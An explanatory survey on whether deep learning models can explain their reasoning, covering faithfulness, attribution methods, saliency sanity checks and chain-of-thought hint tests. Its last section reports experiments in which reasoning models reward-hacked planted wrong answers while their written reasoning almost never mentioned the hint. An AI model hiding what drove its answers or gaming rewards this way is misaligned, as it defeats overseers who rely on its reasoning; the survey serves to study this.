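# Whether Deep Learning Models Can Explain Their Reasoning and Identify Their Failure Modes

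## What it means for a model to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who rely on them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme under that name in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that DARPA defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

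Giving a model's rationale, describing its strengths and weaknesses, and predicting its future behaviour are separate demands. A rationale concerns one decision, such as the refusal of a loan, while strengths and weaknesses concern whole groups of cases. A bank may know from its records that its model misjudges self-employed applicants without knowing why the model refused any one of them. Gunning's 2016 briefing for prospective participants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, phrased these demands as a user's questions, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?"

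Eleven teams set out to build explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed neural networks to make their internal features easier to read. Others built models with a simpler structure, or treated an existing model as a black box and fitted an approximate, more readable model to its behaviour. DARPA judged the explanations by whether users found them satisfying, understood the system better, performed their task better and trusted the system when they should.

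Whether a model can explain its answers is a separate question from whether it reveals how human-like intelligence works. The circuit diagram of a pocket calculator explains every answer the calculator gives, but not how a child learns to add. Conversely, a language model might process sentences in a way that resembles human reading and still give a wrong reason for its answer.

### What happens inside a model

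A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Deep learning means using many such layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs, adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The finished network may work very well, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it works.

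A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers then update these lists. The numbers at one layer and one position in the text are the model's activations there. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running state instead of replacing it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe this running state, the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to:

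state after a layer = state before it + F(state before it)

Here F is what that layer computes. Since every layer only adds, the final state is the token's initial list plus the sum of all the layers' contributions, so researchers can examine what a single layer contributed. The attention mechanism in each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The model converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token. One token is picked and added to the text, and the process repeats.

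Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. The model uses this text as input when it generates the answer, so the text can influence the answer. It does not necessarily do so, because the model's activations may already determine the answer before the chain of thought reaches it.

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer. The human writing it was trained on contains many examples of good-sounding reasons for decisions such as refusing a loan. Attention gives the model access to the activations behind the original answer, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle, but nothing in the process guarantees it.

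### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, and the rest of the subject depends on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

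Suppose a lending model approves applicants who score 600 or more. An applicant scores 570 after losing 60 points for her postcode, 20 for a missed payment and 5 for her modest income. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, the explanation is plausible, since lenders do care about income, but unfaithful, because with an average income she would have scored 575 and the model would still have refused her. Telling her that her postcode counted against her would be faithful, because without that penalty she would have scored 630. However, this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the missed payment. If she moves to a postcode with no penalty and then misses two more payments, she will score 590 and the model will refuse her again, which the explanation gave her no reason to expect.

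The unfaithful letter does more damage. She may spend a year trying to earn more, and a regulator who reads it will not learn that the model penalises people for where they live. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge takes it for the program's real reasoning.

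People therefore cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations. They can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, unless they already know how the model works, in which case they would not need it. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. DARPA's measures were reasonable for a programme about helping users, but an explanation could do well on them and still be false.

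How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently has therefore failed.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should therefore not jump about when the input and the output barely change.
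- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should therefore change the output.

Some tests of a model's explanation assume that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, or that each word in an input has its own separate effect. These assumptions can be wrong, because two programs can sort the same list correctly by different procedures, and the effect of the word "not" depends on the words around it. Failing such a test is evidence against an explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

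Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They ask instead how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. The postcode letter shows why this question is more useful. The letter would serve most applicants from that postcode well but mislead a few.

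A faithful explanation may still describe a bad reason. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, retell the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model was simple enough for doctors to read directly, and it had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment. "This patient has asthma, so the risk is lower" was a true account of the model but dangerous medical advice, since asthma does not protect against pneumonia. The doctors could see the mistake because the explanation was faithful, whereas a more plausible explanation would have hidden it.

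### Sources of explanation, and how to test them

An explanation of a model's output can draw on the input, the model's own words or its internal states. For the lending model, a researcher might score each item on the application form by how much it contributed to the refusal. If the lender uses a language model, the researcher can also ask it for its reasons or read the chain of thought it wrote before the decision. The researcher can also look for activations that represent the postcode and trace what later layers do with them. These explanations may disagree, and agreement between them doesn't prove they are right, since they could all miss the same thing.

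Whatever its source, an explanation is a claim about causes, and correlations are weak evidence for such claims. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier that can predict each applicant's age from the lending model's activations. The activations then contain information about age, but Van Duijn and colleagues warn that this does not show the model uses it for the decision. Age might be present only because it correlates with length of employment, which the model does use.

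An intervention tests the claim by changing something and watching the output. Changing the postcode on the form and running the model again is an intervention on the input. Activation patching does the same to an internal state. The researcher runs a language model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, where it should produce "Paris", and then on one about the Colosseum, where it should not. During the second run the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the first run. The measure is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

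effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch, then patching that one activation restored 0.6 of the 0.8 drop, an effect of 0.75. Because the researcher changed only the activation and held the input fixed, this shows that the activation influenced the output, which a correlation could not have shown.

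Van Duijn and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that patching permits definitive causal claims. A patch can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Large models also often do the same work in several places, so removing one component may change nothing even though the model was using it. Still, an explanation that holds up under an intervention has passed a test it could have failed, and many published explanations have never been tested this way. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda issued with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that many current methods offer only "correlational insight" and warns that automating explanations risks "fluent but unfaithful narratives". Nine years after its first explainability programme began, DARPA still lists producing explanations that people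 can verify as an unsolved problem.

### How well people explain themselves

Before we hold machines to a standard, we should ask whether people meet it. The classic evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly, virtually everyone denied it had mattered.

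In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recall them. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

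Nisbett and Wilson argued that people produce such reasons by consulting a general theory of what usually causes what and reporting whatever cause seems likely. Their best evidence is a study in which women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how facts of that kind would affect a reader. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as accurate. So even a correct report is not evidence of access to one's own reasoning if an outsider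 could have produced it. The same point applies to tests of whether models can introspect.

People's confidence in an explanation of their own behavior is a poor indicator of its accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most confident when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not those causes had any influence.

Nisbett and Wilson's findings have limits, some of which they stated themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, adds that position caused the shoppers' deciding but was not part of it, so we shouldn't expect introspection to find it. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it does not help anyone who wants to know why a decision came out as it did.

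*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger qualification. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films, and participants described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. These results fit fairly well with the earlier evidence. People can often report how they weighed considerations that were in front of them, but they do badly at reporting influences that nobody would count as a reason, such as an item's position on a table.

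A model that gives a false reason for its answer is not necessarily lying, and people make the same mistake. Psychologists call a false account given in good faith "confabulation", and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may show a structural analogue of it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a counterpart to the observer result, in that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. These similarities are only in the outcomes, however, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that human introspection and machine accounts of internal states do not rely on the same mechanisms.

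An unfaithful explanation from a model is not acceptable just because people give them too. A loan officer who misreports her reasons makes familiar mistakes, which colleagues know to look for. Weld and Bansal point out that an AI system can make fewer errors than people overall and still make some that no person would. One model may also decide millions of applications, applying the same hidden penalty in each. There is also much less need to rely on a model's explanation, because its behaviour is easier to test. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare dozens of shoppers to detect the effect of position, because no shopper could make the same choice afresh. An engineer can run the same application through a model repeatedly, changing only the postcode, and record every activation.

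## Explaining an output by the parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The parts, or features, may be the fields of an application form, the pixels of a photograph or the tokens of a prompt. Researchers can draw the scores for a photograph as a heat map, called a saliency map. "Contribution" can mean several things, and the main methods each measure something different.

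Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Let x1 = 1 stand for the job, x2 = 1 for the guarantor, and 0 for the absence of either. The lender's model is

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

and an output of 1 means approval. The applicant is at (1, 1). Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of every feature. Here it is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

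### Five methods on one example

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either feature doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this as a basic fault. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but the function is flat near the input, so the gradients there don't reflect the rise.

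Removing one feature at a time gives the same scores. Without the job the output is still f(0, 1) = 1, so the job scores zero, and so does the guarantor. Each zero is correct, because the applicant would have got the loan with either one alone. But someone who sees both zeros may conclude that neither feature mattered, although she would have been refused if she had had neither.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

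IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example both features equal α along the line, so the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average gradient is 0.5. Each feature changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, so its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

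Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. Then average over every possible order:

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [f(i and the features before it) − f(the features before it)]

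The job raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its average is 0.5, and so is the guarantor's. With n features there are n! orders, which is far too many to try for an image with 10,000 pixels. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, approximates these averages, usually by filling in absent features from other examples in the data. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the approximation assumes features are independent, which real features seldom are.

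*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler one. LIME generates variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with only a few features to the results. Each feature's coefficient is its score. In the example, tiny variations around (1, 1) all give an output of 1, so both coefficients are 0. If LIME instead switches the features fully on and off and counts all four combinations equally, the best-fitting formula has a coefficient of 0.5 for each feature. The explanation therefore depends on which variations the user chooses, even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

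| Method | Question it answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a tiny change in this feature change the output? | 0, 0 |
| Removal | Would the output change if only this feature were absent? | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from the baseline comes through this feature when all features grow together? | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | How much does this feature add, averaged over all orders of adding features? | 0.5, 0.5 |
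| LIME | What weight does this feature have in a simple formula that imitates the model nearby? | 0 to 0.5 each, depending on the variations |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. The output rises only when the second feature is added, so each feature is assigned 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

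The scores also leave out how features combine. A second lender might require both a job and a guarantor, min(x1, x2), and a third might give half a point for each, (x1 + x2)/2. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for all three lenders. But if the applicant loses her job, her output stays at 1 with the original lender, falls to 0 with the second, and falls to 0.5 with the third. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions of this kind, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

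Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution method should have, because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty method from a faulty model or an unnatural test input. Lundberg and Lee likewise showed that only one solution has the properties they wanted. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove new uniqueness results from different lists of properties. Even a correct proof shows only that a formula follows from the listed properties, not that it answers the user's question.

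### Randomising the model

If an attribution method explains a model, its output should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They erased what trained image classifiers had learned by replacing the weights with random values, starting at the output end and working down to the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. They randomised their largest network, Inception v3, in 17 steps. They compared the new maps with the original by several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

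Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient maps and those from GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies that map by GradCAM's, failed in the same way.

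Integrated gradients gave mixed results. When the researchers included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But it stayed high when they ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised much of the network. The formula multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the scores.

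Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the labels but could not have learned any real connection between images and categories. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, an image filter with no trained model, gave maps very similar to those of the failing methods. A person who sees a bird's outline in such a map will probably still find it convincing.

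*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies these results. When a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps are to be expected. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave a different map for the random one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

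### Deleting the important parts

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, the drop after removing the top features, from sufficiency, the drop when only the top features remain. The test has a problem in the lending example, where removing either feature alone has no effect, so any ranking looks bad until both are removed.

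Another problem is that a damaged input may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of test photographs, but on only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

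RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from both the training and the test photographs, then trains new networks from scratch. If the method ranks pixels well, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are deleted. Across three collections of photographs, deleting the pixels ranked highest by gradients, Guided Backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy maps, did worse than a single map.

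Retraining solves one problem but, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, it produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. The new network can learn to use clues that the original ignored, so ROAR partly measures where the useful information in a dataset lies. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test persistently favours blurry maps. ROAR's results for the basic methods are a warning sign, but they cannot show whether a particular map was faithful to a particular network.

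### Disagreement between methods

In practice, people often run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

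The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. One measure was the share of top features that two explanations had in common. Others also reflected the order of the features and whether each pushed the output up or down. The methods often disagreed. When 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

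The gradient and Shapley values gave different scores to the job and the guarantor because they measure different things, so their disagreement is harmless and taking a vote between them would make no sense. Other disagreements come from faults in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on text classifiers and traced part of their disagreement to systematic biases toward certain words or positions in the text.

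Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. On a census dataset, sex could be among the top three for one model and not for another, so an audit for discrimination might flag only one of them. Each explanation can still be faithful to its own model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, so that equally good models may rely on either one, no complete ranking of features can be both faithful to each model and stable across them.

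An attribution method can give a high score to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome in the real world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a large score even though it is useless for predicting the signal on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the many methods that behave this way. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the second sensor, but a scientist looking for the causes of a disease could easily mistake a feature like this for a cause.

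### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects its model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

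The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary in a range around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
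- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and follow different straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B climbs from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But raising x slightly from 1 increases A's output and reduces B's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

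They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The test's sensitivity is its rate of correct detections when the model has one behaviour, and its specificity is its rate of correct rejections when the model has the other. Taking the worst case over all the models allowed,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 50% on both. So raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not justify this conclusion, though it does not show that the study was wrong.

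This is a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and checked the attributions against what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where the test varied single pixels, no method did much better than chance.

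Users can still answer narrower questions. The gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change would matter. All these methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. For nonlinear models, a user can run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect over 90% of the time and gives no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the features do. By the same formula, a single feature needs about five runs. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for someone who already suspects a particular one, such as an applicant's postcode.

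### Attribution in language models

In a language model, the tokens already written are part of the input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that this makes explanations of an output easy to misread. Suppose a model is translating "The dog is black" into French and has written "Le chien est". Those three words help it predict "noir", because an adjective is likely to follow. But an explanation of which part of the English sentence "noir" came from should point to "black".

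Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a model's answers to 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question received only 25%, and most of the rest fell on formatting tokens. Someone using these scores to investigate a false statement in a summary might wrongly conclude that the source document did not contribute to it. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of prompt tokens by attribution changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logarithm changed the ranking even more, to a correlation of 0.47, although the two quantities always rise and fall together.

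Integrated gradients has a further difficulty with text. A point halfway between a blank baseline and the word "black" corresponds to no word, so the method depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training data. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), these unnatural inputs explain why the method performs poorly on language models, where its scores concentrate on the earliest tokens. Nguyen's model also sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection changes abruptly along the line from the baseline, so the scores did not add up as completeness requires. Strictly, the impossibility theorem does not apply to a method that has lost completeness, but that loss is itself a flaw. The scores did carry some information, since their ranking beat random rankings on 91% of tokens in a deletion test and on 78% in the reverse test, which restores the top features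 first.

Not every method beats random scores, though this is a minimal standard. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in two popular tests, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Both use a word's score as the probability of keeping or removing it, so a method that scores every word highly alters the text by a different amount from one that scores only a few words highly. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the sufficiency test, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used the same two tests to rank its own method first and to criticise integrated gradients, so its ranking may partly reflect this flaw.

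Huang and Chan then rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, and compared the methods on two language models, Llama and Mistral, across five datasets. All the methods beat random scores on average when the test kept the important words. When the test removed them, several gradient-based methods were clearly better than random on one model. On the other, the seven existing methods averaged between 0.490 and 0.517, against 0.499 for random scores, and Huang and Chan's own method reached only 0.520. Most methods showed an advantage only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the methods misorder the most important words or because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all.

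Attribution seems to improve when it follows influence through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces how a prompt token affects an early generated token, and how that token affects later ones. On two sets of questions, this method beat simpler attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. However, the comparisons were again deletion tests, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues are unreliable for language models. If a researcher deletes a passage that contains the answer, the model may answer from memory, so the output stays the same even if the model relied on the passage the first time. The model may also refuse to answer a mangled prompt.

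*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts how changes to the input affect the output, and if the model was trained to handle inputs changed in that way. By this standard, gradients fail because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion methods fail because ordinary models were not trained on text with gaps. One remedy for the second problem is to train models on masked text, but this does not help with the many models already in use.

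Researchers can also apply these methods to a model's internal features instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features in a small language model and altered each one to measure its actual effect on the output. The SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

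## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what drove its answer

Scoring each word of a prompt can show which words mattered, but not what the model did with them. A model's chain of thought seems to fill that gap because it reads like someone working through the problem, and many researchers treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It estimates that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the reasoning text were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

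### The hint test

In the usual test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that names an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The test requires no access to the model's internal states.

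Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, each with and without a hint. In 200 cases the answer changes to the hinted option, and in 50 of those the reasoning mentions the hint. The score is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The other 800 cases don't count because nothing shows that the hint affected the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention it may be accurate.

Some of the 200 changes may have nothing to do with the hint. A model picks its tokens partly at random and may give a different answer when asked the same question twice. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from changes to options that the hint did not name. Suppose each question has four options, and 40 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 moves to the hinted option were probably random too. With n options,

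corrected score = mentions ÷ (changes to the hinted option − changes to other options ÷ (n − 2))

which here gives 50 ÷ 180, or 28%. The correction assumes that random changes spread evenly over the options. That is a poor assumption when the hint is correct, since a model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to land on the right answer than on any particular wrong one.

A low score means that people who read only the reasoning would usually not learn what changed the answer. A high score is less informative because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model's reasoning might include every planted hint and still omit other influences on the answer.

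### Early experiments

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one experiment, they put several worked examples before each question and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which predate reasoning models, often chose (A) for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, yet the explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

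In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and checked what answer the model would give at that point. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably did not produce it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. The answers depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others.

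The same text can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A hint might lead a model to write a long argument for C that never mentions the hint, and the final answer might still depend on every sentence of that argument. Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning can shape the answer and still be unfaithful, and that reasoning written after the answer was settled can still be accurate. Barez and colleagues add that a changed answer may only show that the edit confused the model, as in deletion tests on photographs.

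### Hints, rewards and reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought, leave out less. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or false metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

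Averaged over all kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the troubling kinds, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models mentioned the hint less often when the question was harder.

The researchers then tried to raise the score by training. They suspected that Claude left out hints because it barely needed its reasoning on these questions. They therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make it rely more on its reasoning in difficult mathematics and coding problems. The score first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU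 and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training of the same kind.

A last experiment tested reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning to catch cheating there would have missed nearly all of it. In one example, the model was asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long case for fish and never mentioned the hint.

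Anthropic lists several limits to these results: the situations were contrived, the questions were multiple choice, and the models came from only two companies. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks that require written reasoning.

### Why the scores disagree

Researchers have since run the hint test on R1 several times, and their results differ so much that the details of the method clearly matter.

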